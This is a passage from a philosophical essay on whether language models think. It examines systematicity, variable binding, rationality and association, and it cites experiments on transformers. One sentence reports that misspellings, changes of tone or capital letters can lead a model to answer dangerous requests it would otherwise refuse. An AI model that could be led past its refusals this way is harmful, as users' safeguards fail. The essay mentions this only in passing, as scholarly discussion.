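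The claim of necessity resembles the requirement premise of a denial, but Newell and Simon offered it as an empirical hypothesis that could be false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease. Their evidence included programs that solved problems and played chess, and symbolic models of how people solve problems. They also pointed out that the hypothesis had no serious rival, because no other theory of intelligence was as specific as a computer program. That argument is much weaker now that neural networks, which are just as specific, can do many of the same tasks.

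We also can't use the hypothesis to determine in advance which systems lack symbols. If a language model acts with general intelligence, the hypothesis predicts that we will find a symbol system when we analyse it. If we looked carefully and found none, we would have a reason to doubt the hypothesis.

### The language of thought

Jerry Fodor, whose simple account of belief Grzankowski and his co-authors borrowed, also held that we think in an internal code structured like a language, which he called the language of thought. It needn't be a spoken language such as English, so animals could have one too.

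Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), describe two features of such a code. First, a complex representation has parts, and its meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they are arranged. Second, mental processes respond to this arrangement. For example, someone who believes that it is cold and windy can conclude that it is cold by detaching "P" from a representation with the form "P and Q", and the same process works whatever P and Q are about.

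*Connectionist Languages of Thought* points out that the language of thought hypothesis doesn't require every mental symbol to be complex, or every faculty of the mind to contain complex symbols. A system could therefore have a language of thought even if much of its processing worked in some other way.

Fodor and Pylyshyn call an architecture with these two features "classical". They contrast it with connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. In the networks they had in mind, one unit might become active for "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John". We can see from the labels that the two thoughts are related, but the units themselves have no parts in common.

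### The argument from systematicity

A tourist can learn from a phrase book how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, and still have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn observe that nobody knows their native language in this way. They believe that thought is similar, because anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They call this property systematicity, and they argue from it roughly as follows:

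1. Thought is systematic.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind's architecture should explain it.
3. A classical architecture explains it, because the two thoughts are made of the same parts.
4. A connectionist architecture doesn't explain it, because a network could have either representation without the other.
5. If a network is systematic because it implements a classical system, the classical system provides the explanation.
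6. So the mind has a classical architecture.

Suppose a mind has symbols for 100 people and 20 relations, such as loving and fearing, and a rule that any two names can go with any relation. From these 120 symbols it can build 20 × 100 × 100 = 200,000 thoughts. The symbols and rule that let it think "John loves Mary" also let it think "Mary loves John". A network with a separate unit for each thought would need 200,000 units, and removing one unit would delete only one thought.

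The same problem arises for inference. Suppose someone could conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and also from a similar sentence about four people, but not from one about three. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that we never find minds like this, but that nothing in a connectionist architecture rules them out. A network's ability to draw such conclusions could even depend on which day it had learned the sentence.

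A connectionist might reply that only systematic networks happen to occur in nature. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that we would then need to know why, and that a classical architecture is the only known mechanism that could ensure this. *Systematicity redux* presents connectionists with a dilemma. Either they can't explain systematicity and so lack an adequate theory of the mind, or they explain it by implementing a language of thought and so offer no alternative to the classical theory.

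This dilemma is a problem for someone who wants a connectionist theory of the *human* mind, but it doesn't show that neural networks can't think. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a classical system, and a network that did so would have the symbols they thought humans have. So we can't infer that a language model lacks a language of thought just because it is a neural network.

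### Smolensky's distributed symbols

In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987), Paul Smolensky showed how a network could represent structure without a separate unit for each part. His method, the tensor product representation, gives each role (such as the one who loves) and each filler (such as John) its own vector. To put a filler in a role, it multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, producing a grid of numbers. It then adds together the grids for all the roles.

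Here is a small example with invented numbers:

John = (1, 2), Mary = (3, 1)

lover = (0.6, 0.8), loved = (0.8, −0.6)

For "John loves Mary", we combine *lover* with *John* and *loved* with *Mary*, and add the results:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---:|---:|
| First row | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 |
| Second row | 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1 | 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1 |

No single number in this grid stands for John, because John and Mary both contribute to all four. But we can still find out who loves whom. The numbers for *lover* are 0.6 and 0.8. If we multiply the first row by 0.6 and the second by 0.8, then add the results, we get (1, 2), which is John's vector. If we use the numbers for *loved* instead, we get (3, 1), which is Mary's. "Mary loves John" produces a different grid from the same four vectors.

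Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in a 1990 paper that when a classical system has the symbol for "John loves Mary", it also has the symbol for "John", which can have effects of its own. In Smolensky's grid, they argued, the pattern for John could be worked out but is not itself present. Fodor (1997) also objected, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, that Smolensky's vectors encode classical trees, the branching diagrams that show how the parts of a sentence fit together. If the trees explain why thought is systematic, the vectors only store them.

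This complaint matters less to the question of whether a network can think. If a later part of the network can recover John from the grid and act on the result, the network can use its representation of John in different combinations. A critic would have to explain why thought needs more than that. We do need evidence that the network itself uses the pattern, not just that a mathematician can extract it.

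### Do classical systems guarantee systematicity?

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa accepted that connectionists had no explanation of systematicity, but argued that classical theorists didn't have one either. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell his example of a classical computer with symbols for John, Mary, Jane and some relations. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reverse sentences. The meanings of its sentences depend on their parts, but the computer isn't systematic.

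Aizawa compares this with the history of astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun. Ptolemy, who thought everything went round the Earth, had to add a special assumption to explain this. In Copernicus's theory, it follows from both planets orbiting closer to the Sun than we do. Aizawa thinks that a good explanation of systematicity should work like Copernicus's, without a special assumption, but that classical theorists have to add one about which combinations the system allows. In *The Systematicity of Inference* (2003), Aizawa concludes that both sides rely on arbitrary hypotheses, which undermine their explanations.

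Classical theorists can reply that Aizawa's computer is contrived. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, say that classical systems are systematic "by default". To block "Mary loves John", a programmer has to restrict where the symbol for Mary can go, which makes the system more complicated. This is a good reply, but it weakens the original argument. If a classical architecture only makes systematicity more likely, we can ask whether something else could make it likely in a network too.

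Training might be the kind of mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, if it reliably leads networks to learn reusable parts. In ordinary text, most names appear both before and after verbs like "loves", and a network with limited capacity may do better by learning such parts than by storing every combination.

### How systematic are people and animals?

People don't always behave systematically. Most of us can follow "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", but struggle with "the man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", although both put clauses inside other clauses. Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited memory, which affects our performance, rather than to a lack of competence.

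This is plausible for the second sentence, but it makes the claim that thought is systematic harder to test, because we could blame any failure on performance. If we make this allowance for people, we should also consider it for networks. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that people and language models both judge whether an argument is valid partly by whether its conclusion is believable. They think people often use rules of thumb that depart from strict symbolic rules, and that networks trained on symbolic tasks may describe this behaviour better than purely symbolic models.

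We know even less about animals. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine an animal that could learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle, but never one of a triangle larger than a square. They bet that such gaps are rare, though they allow exceptions for things like the shape of a predator, which an animal may recognise as a whole.

Experiments on animals can also mislead us. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which an animal sees two matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair. Researchers found that some animals were responding to how varied the shapes were overall, which doesn't require thinking about relations. So success on the task doesn't show that an animal understands the relation "same", although it had seemed to.

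Fodor and Pylyshyn call it an empirical question whether animals have systematic minds. If they are right, systematicity isn't part of what "thought" means, because otherwise we could settle the question without studying any animals. Suppose we found a bird that could represent a hawk as being above it but couldn't represent itself as being above a hawk. If it hid when it saw the hawk and came out when the hawk left, we would need to explain its strange and limited mind, but we wouldn't have to conclude that it had no beliefs about hawks.

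The philosopher Gareth Evans gave a better reason to think that systematicity is essential. He argued in 1982 that someone who thinks that John is happy must have an idea of John and an idea of being happy. She must therefore be able to think that John is sad, if she knows what being sad is, and that Mary is happy, if she has an idea of Mary. If she couldn't, we would have no clear reason to say that her thought was about John in particular. But Evans was describing a thinker's abilities and didn't claim that they depend on internal symbols. A network that could reliably recombine its ideas would meet his requirement, whatever mechanism it used.

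### Testing networks on new combinations

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published an experiment in *Nature* that they presented as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They trained a small transformer on thousands of invented languages, in which made-up words stood for coloured discs or for ways of rearranging them. In one language, "fep" might mean a blue disc and "blicket" "repeat three times", so "fep blicket" would mean three blue discs. For each problem, the network was given some examples from a new language and then had to translate another string. In the main tests, one colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, and the network had to combine it with the other words.

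Lake and Baroni reported that one version of the network was perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that version on 100 new strings from the same kind of language, trying each string with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the strings right every time, 24 some of the time and 25 never. On one string, its accuracy was 62% when the new colour was green and only 16% when it was yellow, although the choice of colour would make no difference to someone who understood the rules.

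In Lake and Baroni's training data, the rules always produced between two and eight discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network couldn't learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. It failed even when the answer was among the examples and only had to be copied. They also trained new versions without any rules of length four, and these couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, although their training included both shorter and longer rules.

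Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found related problems. When they ignored which words stood for which colours and rules, 179 of 200 validation questions used a combination of rules already seen in training. The network could have done well on these by remembering familiar patterns. On the three sets of questions where it did worst, it was right only 41%, 52% and 54% of the time, and in one of them it confused "twice" with "thrice".

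These results are good evidence that this network hadn't learned a general idea of repetition. They don't show that people would do better, because nobody tested people on the new problems. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would, and it is hard to imagine an adult who can repeat a disc three or five times but not four.

Generalising from this network to all transformers would be a mistake because the network was small, had a tiny vocabulary and learned only one kind of task. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention that GPT-4, a much larger model from 2023, scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but later models are far more capable.

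In 2025, Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, reviewed the evidence about large models and concluded that networks were still worse than people at combining familiar parts, but that the gap was "smaller than ever before". Even in 2019, about 67% of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure that didn't appear in its training data. Later models could combine ideas that had probably never appeared together, for example by proving in a Shakespearean poem that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

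But Griffiths and colleagues also describe failures. A misspelling, a change of tone or some capital letters could make a model answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. We can't say exactly how large the remaining gap was, because they don't measure it with a single number and some of their evidence comes from striking examples. Still, a model with gaps like these is very different from a phrase book.

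### What counts as a new combination

The linguistic version of the John and Mary test is too easy for a large language model, because its training data contain so many sentences about people called John and Mary. Vegner and colleagues use distinctions Robert Hadley proposed in 1994. A system is *weakly* systematic if it can understand new sentences in which every word is in a position where it has appeared before. For example, it might learn "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", and then understand "Mary loves John". It is *strongly* systematic if it can also understand a word in a position where it has never appeared, including inside a more complex sentence.

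Many tests don't establish which kind a network has. SCAN, a well-known test from 2018, asks networks to translate commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into sequences of actions. Vegner and colleagues report other researchers' argument that a network can do well on SCAN by using simple tricks, without any structured representations.

Even a good test gives only indirect evidence of what happens inside a network. If the network fails, it may have no structured representations, or it may have them but be unable to use them on that task. If it succeeds, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has structured representations, but Vegner and colleagues think we should look inside to check. They therefore distinguish *behavioural* systematicity, which is about what a system does, from *representational* systematicity, which is about the states that produce its behaviour.

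### Variables inside a transformer

To use symbols flexibly, a system must attach values to variables, as when a program sets x to 5 and later looks up x. This is called variable binding, and transformers have no built-in component for it. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) investigated whether a transformer could learn it.

They trained a transformer from scratch on 450,000 short programs. Each program had 16 lines that gave a value to a variable, and a last line that asked for the value of one of them. A simplified program might contain these lines:

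k = 2

j = k

w = j

What is w?

To answer, the network has to trace w to j, j to k, and k to 2. The chains had up to four steps, and the programs contained other chains that led to wrong answers.

At first the network learned only that the answer should be a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. It then began to choose digits from the first two lines. This raised its accuracy to 56% because the longer chains often started there. After much more training, it was right on over 99.9% of programs it hadn't been trained on.

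To find out how, Wu and colleagues ran the network on two versions of a program that differed only in the digit at the start of the chain. They copied some of the internal activity from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed. This let them follow the digit as the network passed it from one line of the chain to the next in successive layers. They also found that the network represented digits and variable names in separate parts of its activity. The answer changed as they predicted 92% of the time when they replaced only the part for digits, and 87% of the time when they replaced only the part for variable names.

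This is much better evidence of recombination than a correct answer. The network could attach any of ten digits to any of 26 letters, and the researchers could change either the digit or the letter without changing the other. The representations also had causal effects, which answers the objection that the parts of a distributed representation exist only in a mathematician's analysis.

The test programs came from the same source as the training programs, so we don't know whether the network could follow a chain of ten steps. In programs with four steps, the researchers could trace the digit only partway along the chain. The network also still used its earlier shortcut when the answer was on the first line, so its overall method combined that shortcut with a more general procedure.

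Large language models seem to do something similar with ordinary language. Wu and colleagues describe research by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt on the Pythia and LLaMA families of models. If a text says where each of two people lives, a model has to keep track of who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt found that the models do this by adding matching tags to their representations of the things that belong together. They found these tags in every sufficiently large model in both families and could move them from one task to another.

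A transformer's fixed design therefore doesn't prevent it from learning to bind variables. Lake and Baroni's network was also a transformer, so its failures probably had more to do with its size and training than with that design. A critic could still say that a particular model binds variables in only a few situations, or that its tags are too limited to count as a language of thought. Those claims depend on what researchers find in that model.

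### Explaining systematicity and having it

Goodale and Mascarenhas argue that even perfectly systematic behaviour wouldn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They imagine a group of minds whose language has exactly four sentences, "a loves a", "a loves b", "b loves a" and "b loves b", with "loves" standing for any relation. A list would be the easiest way to store the sentences, but it wouldn't explain why every one of these minds has all four rather than only three. To explain that, we have to describe the sentences as combinations of two names and a relation.

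This is a reasonable demand on a theory of the human mind. Eponon and colleagues apply the same standard to today's AI. They compare techniques such as chain of thought to Ptolemy's extra assumption, because these improve a model's behaviour without making systematicity follow from its basic design.

But training can give a network representations that its basic design doesn't guarantee, as it did with Othello-GPT. A network that can recombine its representations has this ability even if its design doesn't explain why. So even if connectionism fails to explain why *all* human minds are systematic, a particular network could still think.

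Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude only that human minds have a classical architecture, so the critic still has to show that *every* thinker needs one. Even the claim about humans is disputed. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that symbols describe the problems people have to solve, such as understanding a sentence, and that the processes people use to solve them may be closer to those of a neural network. If they are right, a requirement for classical symbols would rule out people as thinkers too.

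She also has to say what would count as a symbol. If any pattern we can decode is a symbol, most trained networks have plenty of them. If only the neatly separated symbols of a conventional computer program count, brains may not have any. A more reasonable standard is that a system must have representations of things and relations that it can recombine widely and that affect what it does next. To show that a language model fails this standard, researchers would have to look for such representations with methods that could find them, and show that the model's successes don't depend on them.

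The evidence so far makes this harder to show. In the earlier example, a person gave a language model a 40% chance of thinking if the structured-symbol theory is true. If the experiments on variable binding persuaded her to raise that figure to 70%, her overall probability that the model thinks would rise from 49% to 58%. The increase is small because she gave the theory only a 30% chance of being true.

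Gaps in a model's ability to recombine ideas may still be evidence about its thoughts. If a model could use "yellow" correctly in some combinations but not in others that are just as simple, we would have reason to doubt that it had a general idea of yellow. If it failed in almost every new combination, we would have reason to doubt that it was thinking about colours at all. But people also have partial and unreliable ideas, so a few gaps aren't enough to show that a system has no thoughts.

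## Does thought require responding to reasons?

A system could recombine its ideas freely and still never believe one thing because of another. Someone who thinks it rained last night may conclude that the street is wet, then give up that conclusion when she learns that a roof covers the street. Some philosophers believe that anything that thinks must respond to reasons in this way, and that language models don't.

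### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang argue as follows:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

They call a thinker "rational" if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail the conclusion or confirm it, meaning they give it some support. A rational thinker can therefore make many mistakes, as people do.

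The second premise is compatible with most of ChatGPT's answers being sensible, because "rational" has two senses, which *Are language models rational?* (2024) separates. In the thinner sense, a system is rational if it behaves intelligently. In the other sense, its beliefs must also arise in the right way from its other internal states. Stoljar and Zhang's definition uses this second sense, whereas a student who guesses every exam answer correctly does well only in the first.

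They hold that ChatGPT's evidence is always about patterns in words. Suppose it learns that "France" often follows "Paris is in" and concludes that Paris is in France. The evidence is about words and the conclusion is about a city, so this would be like concluding that Paris is small because "Paris" has five letters. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) draws a similar contrast. People who see smoke infer a real fire because they know that fires cause smoke. A language model given the word "smoke" often produces "fire" because the two words occur together in its training data.

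But people also draw conclusions about the world from words. A driver who reads "bridge closed" on a sign has good evidence that the bridge is closed, because she knows road signs are usually right. To support their second premise, Stoljar and Zhang have to show that ChatGPT, if it thinks, has no beliefs that connect words with the world. Its training on text doesn't establish this, since Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves but came to represent the board.

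Stoljar and Zhang accept that ChatGPT's conclusions might be about words too. Its inferences might then be correct, though only about tokens. A system that mostly infers correctly about tokens is rational by their definition, so if ChatGPT does this, the second premise is false. ChatGPT would then think, although, like the octopus, it would be limited in what it could think about.

Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any system that works by predicting the next word will give inconsistent probabilities. For example, if a system gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Together the bets cost $1.10 and return $1 whether or not it rains. This would be a limit on the architecture, but people's probabilities are often inconsistent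 too, so *ideal* rationality can't be a requirement for thought.

### Bad inferences are still inferences

Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise. They argue that an irrational system makes incorrect inferences, and that making any inference, even an incorrect one, is thinking. If ChatGPT were irrational, that would therefore prove that it thinks. A maths teacher who finds a faulty step in a student's work doesn't conclude that the student made no inference.

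The word "inference" can mislead here, because engineers use it for any run of a trained model. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that what people call reasoning in language models is not meaningfully different from inference in a statistical sense. A weather forecasting program also makes inferences in that sense, so the paper's claim doesn't settle whether a language model moves between thoughts.

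Philosophers disagree about what counts as inference in the relevant sense, so Gottlieb and colleagues test their claim on three accounts. The most demanding is Paul Boghossian's. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he says that when we infer, we make one belief our basis for another, and others can assess whether it is a good basis and hold us responsible for reasoning well or badly. He thinks this is possible only if we *take* our premises to support our conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. He describes a depressive who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he doesn't take his fun to be evidence of suffering, so he hasn't inferred anything. On this account, someone who draws a conclusion because he mistakes a bad reason for a good one has still made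 an inference.

In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies rejects Boghossian's requirement because he doesn't think it can explain all the knowledge we ordinarily believe we get by inference. The requirement also rules out inference by machines very quickly. Boghossian excludes them because we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, though we may blame their designers or users. But he also excludes other animals. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, and stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless. Even if this isn't inference in Boghossian's sense, the plover may still believe that the animal is harmless. Boghossian says that we can choose which notion of inference to study, and he chose his to assess how well people manage their beliefs.

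In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) count a transition as an inference if a rule in the system's architecture produces it because of how the thoughts are structured. They don't require responsibility or even awareness. Someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will normally also think that Bertha is a cow, and the same rule would take her from "red car" to "car". The rule has to be part of how the mind works. If we always needed a further belief that our premises support our conclusion, we would need another belief to apply that one, and so on without end, as in the puzzle Lewis Carroll published in 1895.

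In one experiment, people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, and then p appeared for only 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made q easier for them to process. When q appeared instead, it didn't make p easier to process, although the sentence had brought both to mind. People seem to draw the valid inference from p to q automatically, but not the invalid one from q to p.

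This account doesn't require the rules to be good. A mind could have a rule that leads from "the street is wet" and "if it rained, the street is wet" to "it rained", although a burst pipe could also have wet the street. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat some other mistakes as interference with good rules. If a blow to the head makes someone conclude that Bob Dylan is Jesus, she has made a performance error, which is possible only if she already has the ability to infer.

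Cameron Buckner's account is the least demanding, because he wants it to cover animals and infants. He treats inference as a judgement that the present situation is similar to earlier ones. Lions usually avoid giraffes, which can kick them to death, but some lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine that a storm leaves slightly too little sand to trap the giraffe. A lioness who can't see the difference attacks and gets kicked in the head, but she has still made a judgement, even though it was wrong.

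### How often must a thinker be right?

All three accounts support the claim that a bad inference is still an inference, but Stoljar and Zhang could accept that. A chess player who makes an illegal move by mistake is still playing chess, but someone who makes only illegal moves isn't. Perhaps a thinker can likewise infer badly sometimes, but not always. Stoljar and Zhang defend their first premise along these lines, arguing that if a supposed thinker *never* had beliefs that supported its conclusions, it would be better to assume that it wasn't a thinker.

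Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account answers this best, because on their account a mind that had only bad rules would still make inferences by following them. The answer is less clear on Boghossian's account, because it is hard to imagine how someone could take one thing to support another if she had never once got this right.

Even if Stoljar and Zhang are right about this extreme case, that doesn't establish their premise. Their definition of rationality requires a thinker to infer correctly in most cases, but they defend the premise by considering only a thinker who never does. A conspiracy theorist who inferred correctly a third of the time would fail the definition but would obviously still be thinking. Their defence supports only the weaker premise that a thinker must sometimes respond correctly to its evidence. To reach their conclusion from that premise, they would have to show that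 ChatGPT, if it thinks, never responds correctly to its evidence, and a few clear cases of it doing so would prove them wrong.

### A test for association

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that language models don't infer at all, and that any thinking they do is only association.

Two mental states are associated if one activates the other without a rule or another mental process in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* gives the example of salt and pepper. It also distinguishes associating green with toucans from judging that a toucan is green, because an association only makes one idea bring up the other.

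Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish association from inference by how we can change them. If you learned that bananas are really red, and that pranksters had shown you yellow ones all your life, you would stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. But if you vomit after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, its smell may make you feel sick long afterwards, even if you find out that someone had poisoned the fish.

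To get rid of the association, you could smell lutefisk many times without becoming ill, which psychologists call *extinction*. Or you could use *counterconditioning*, which gives the association an opposite value, for example by pairing the smell with something you enjoy.

Association and inference can also have opposite effects. People who suffer through a humiliating initiation to join a group often like the group more afterwards. If they only associated the group with their suffering, they would like it less. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that a new member unconsciously reasons that he isn't stupid, that only a stupid person would go through this for a bad group, and that the group must therefore be excellent.

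Gottlieb and colleagues turn the difference into a test. If extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition between two mental states, but reasons can't, the transition is probably associative. The test counts only direct changes because brain surgery could disrupt any kind of thinking. They then review the ways people change a language model's behavior.

### Training and temperature

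One way is to continue pretraining. Gottlieb and colleagues imagine a model trained on a single sentence, Noam Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The model always continues "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then train it on Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", the habit gradually disappears, which they call extinction.

Another is to train a model on human ratings. If a model generates replies that call a user's question stupid, and raters score them low, the training algorithm adjusts the weights until the model stops generating them. Gottlieb and colleagues compare the low score to a shock that teaches a dog to stay in the yard, and classify the training as counterconditioning.

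These comparisons are reasonable, but they don't show that the resulting transitions are associations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that associative learning can produce mental structures other than associations. A child whose father always makes dinner when he comes home may come to associate his arrival with dinner, or she may learn that *if* he is home, dinner will come soon, and she can reason with that. Gottlieb and colleagues cite a 2023 paper as evidence that transformers don't bind variables, but Wu and colleagues' network learned to bind them through ordinary training.

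A user can also change a model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks the next token. The network gives each possible token a score z, and the program turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

P(tokenᵢ) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose that only two words can follow "Paris is in", "France" with a score of 2 and "Europe" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "France" is 88%. It falls to 73% at a temperature of 2 and rises to 98% at 0.5. The network's scores are the same each time, so Gottlieb and colleagues are right that changing the temperature doesn't directly change any link between Paris and France.

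Training can change almost anything a network does, including any inferences it makes. The result of the test therefore depends on whether reasons can also change a model's transitions, and conversation is the obvious place to look.

### Changing a model's mind in conversation

If a model gives Baltimore as the capital of Texas, a user can point out that Baltimore isn't in Texas, and the model will probably correct its answer. It can also learn from examples. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, the model can correctly pair 4 with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this looks like learning, and not much like *associative* learning.

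They still deny that the user has changed the model's transitions by giving it a reason. They argue that a reason can move someone only if she believes it. A language model's lasting beliefs, if it has any, are plausibly in its weights, and a conversation doesn't change the weights. So what a user types can't become one of the model's beliefs, and therefore can't be its reason for anything.

This argument would also wrongly deny that some people have beliefs. A woman with severe amnesia who is told that the bridge ahead is closed will take another road, even though she will forget why within ten minutes. She believes that the bridge is closed for long enough to act on it, and she doesn't need to store that belief permanently. A language model also has temporary states, such as the tags Feng and Steinhardt found that keep track of who lives where. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements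 as thoughts, along with standing beliefs, so they need a reason to think that these temporary states can't be judgements.

We may even expect a system that infers to have fixed weights. Telling someone that a roof covers the street gives her a new premise without changing the rules by which she reasons. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, those rules stay the same while her beliefs change. A model's weights could serve as the rules, and the text of the conversation could supply the premises.

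The test has another difficulty. It counts a transition as associative if *only* extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that conversation doesn't seem to be either of these. If conversation directly changes a model's transitions, they don't meet this condition, whether or not we call the change rational. Gottlieb and colleagues therefore have to say that conversation doesn't change the transitions at all, and they do suggest that saying otherwise is "a bit forced". The model will make the same mistake about Baltimore in a new conversation, but the woman with amnesia might also forget about the bridge and set off towards it again.

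They also consider whether a user's reasons could work by directing the model's attention. They rely on the philosopher Susanna Siegel's view that attention is rational or irrational only if the conclusion of an inference controls it. For example, an employer may infer from a prejudice that certain details of a job application matter, and attend only to those. To find out whether a model's attention is controlled this way, we would first have to know whether the model makes inferences. This is a fair point, but it leaves open whether models make inferences, so it gives us no reason to think that they only associate.

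### Does it matter whether the reason is good?

We can learn more about whether a system responds to reasons by varying the reasons it is given. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a puzzle about plants that double in area every day and cover a lake in 10 days. They cover half the lake after nine days, but many people answer five. Fewer than 40% of people solved problems of this type. GPT-3 solved less than 5% when given only the problem, but it could reach correct answers when it wrote out its reasoning and received feedback from the researchers.

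Suppose a model answers "five", a user reminds it that the plants double every day, and it changes its answer to "nine". It may have used the reminder as a premise. But it may instead change its answer whenever someone objects, or it may have seen so many similar puzzles that "doubles" and "half" trigger the response "one day earlier".

We can also raise bad objections to check whether the model gives way to any objection. If it abandons correct answers after 85% of bad objections and wrong answers after 90% of good ones, the quality of the objection makes little difference. The quality would matter a great deal if the first figure were 10% instead.

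We can check for a learned link with "one day earlier" by adding a fact that changes the answer. Suppose the plants finish covering the lake on a Monday evening, and the model's answer is that they first covered half of it on Sunday evening. If we add that the plants don't grow on Sundays, the answer should change to Saturday evening. A model that reliably made changes like this in many unfamiliar problems would be doing what we ordinarily call responding to a reason.

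According to *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, researchers in 2024 found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless explicitly asked to criticise them. This is a serious weakness, but the result would be odd if the models couldn't respond to reasons at all. It looks more like these older models had the ability but often failed to use it, as people do when they aren't paying attention.

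### Models that correct themselves

Gottlieb and colleagues don't discuss reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Such a model may write "five days", then write that this can't be right because the plants double every day, and finally answer "nine". Nobody has corrected it, and its weights haven't changed.

The argument about fixed weights applies here too. It implies that if a model writes a hundred steps, finds a mistake in step 40 and redoes all the steps after it, the mistake can't have been its reason for redoing them. The same conclusion would follow however well the model did this, so we can't use the argument to judge whether one model responds to reasons better than another.

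Developers often train these models by rewarding them for correct final answers, and Gottlieb and colleagues could also call this counterconditioning. But a teacher also marks a child's sums right or wrong, and the child may still learn a method of addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Associationist Theories of Thought* adds that associationists have often struggled to explain how creatures learn from consequences.

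A model may not have reached its answer for the reasons it wrote down. Boghossian thinks that when people say "so" or "therefore", they show that they take their premises to support their conclusion. But a language model could write these words out of habit, as it could "let me think about that". The evidence is better if the written steps affect the answer. To test this, researchers could change "double" to "triple" in the middle of a chain of thought and see whether the rest of the calculation changes to match.

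Association alone could plausibly explain a step between "Paris" and "France". It becomes a less plausible explanation the more often a model applies the same method correctly to unfamiliar subjects, because we would expect a system that followed a rule to do this.

### Is association a kind of thought?

There may be no sharp line between responding to reasons and merely associating. Buckner argues in *Transitional Gradation in the Mind* that psychological kinds can shade into one another through a series of slightly different forms, especially as a learner becomes an expert. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* describes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inferences in language. Newen and Sreckovic, in *Rethinking Inference*, also reject a single standard for inference and propose several dimensions instead, because some animals succeed at reasoning tasks without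 language. If these views are right, a language model could be partway between them, and saying that it only associates might be too simple.

Even if Gottlieb and colleagues are right that a model only associates, a critic would still have to show that association isn't thought. Associationism is one of the oldest theories of human thought, and David Hume used it to explain the whole course of our ideas. He may have been wrong about how people think, but he wasn't in effect claiming that nobody thinks, as he would have been if association couldn't be thought.

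A critic could make a better argument from the example of the toucan. If "green" only brought up "toucan", and the model never judged that anything was green, it would have no judgements to move between and wouldn't be thinking in the sense at issue. Gottlieb and colleagues don't rule this out, because they assume that the model has mental states that represent the world. But judgements can be associated too, as the depressive's are. If a model had judgements and moved between them only by association, it would think, though in a way that no argument could correct. Its developers would have to retrain it to change its judgements, and its users would have good reason not to rely on it for anything that requires weighing evidence.

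## What can mathematics prove that an architecture cannot do?

Critics usually rely on experiments to show that a language model lacks something, and a better model may overturn the result a year later. But computer scientists have proved that networks of a certain design can't solve some problems, no matter how they are trained. If thought required solving those problems, such a proof could justify denying that these networks have the architecture for thought.

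### Five cups

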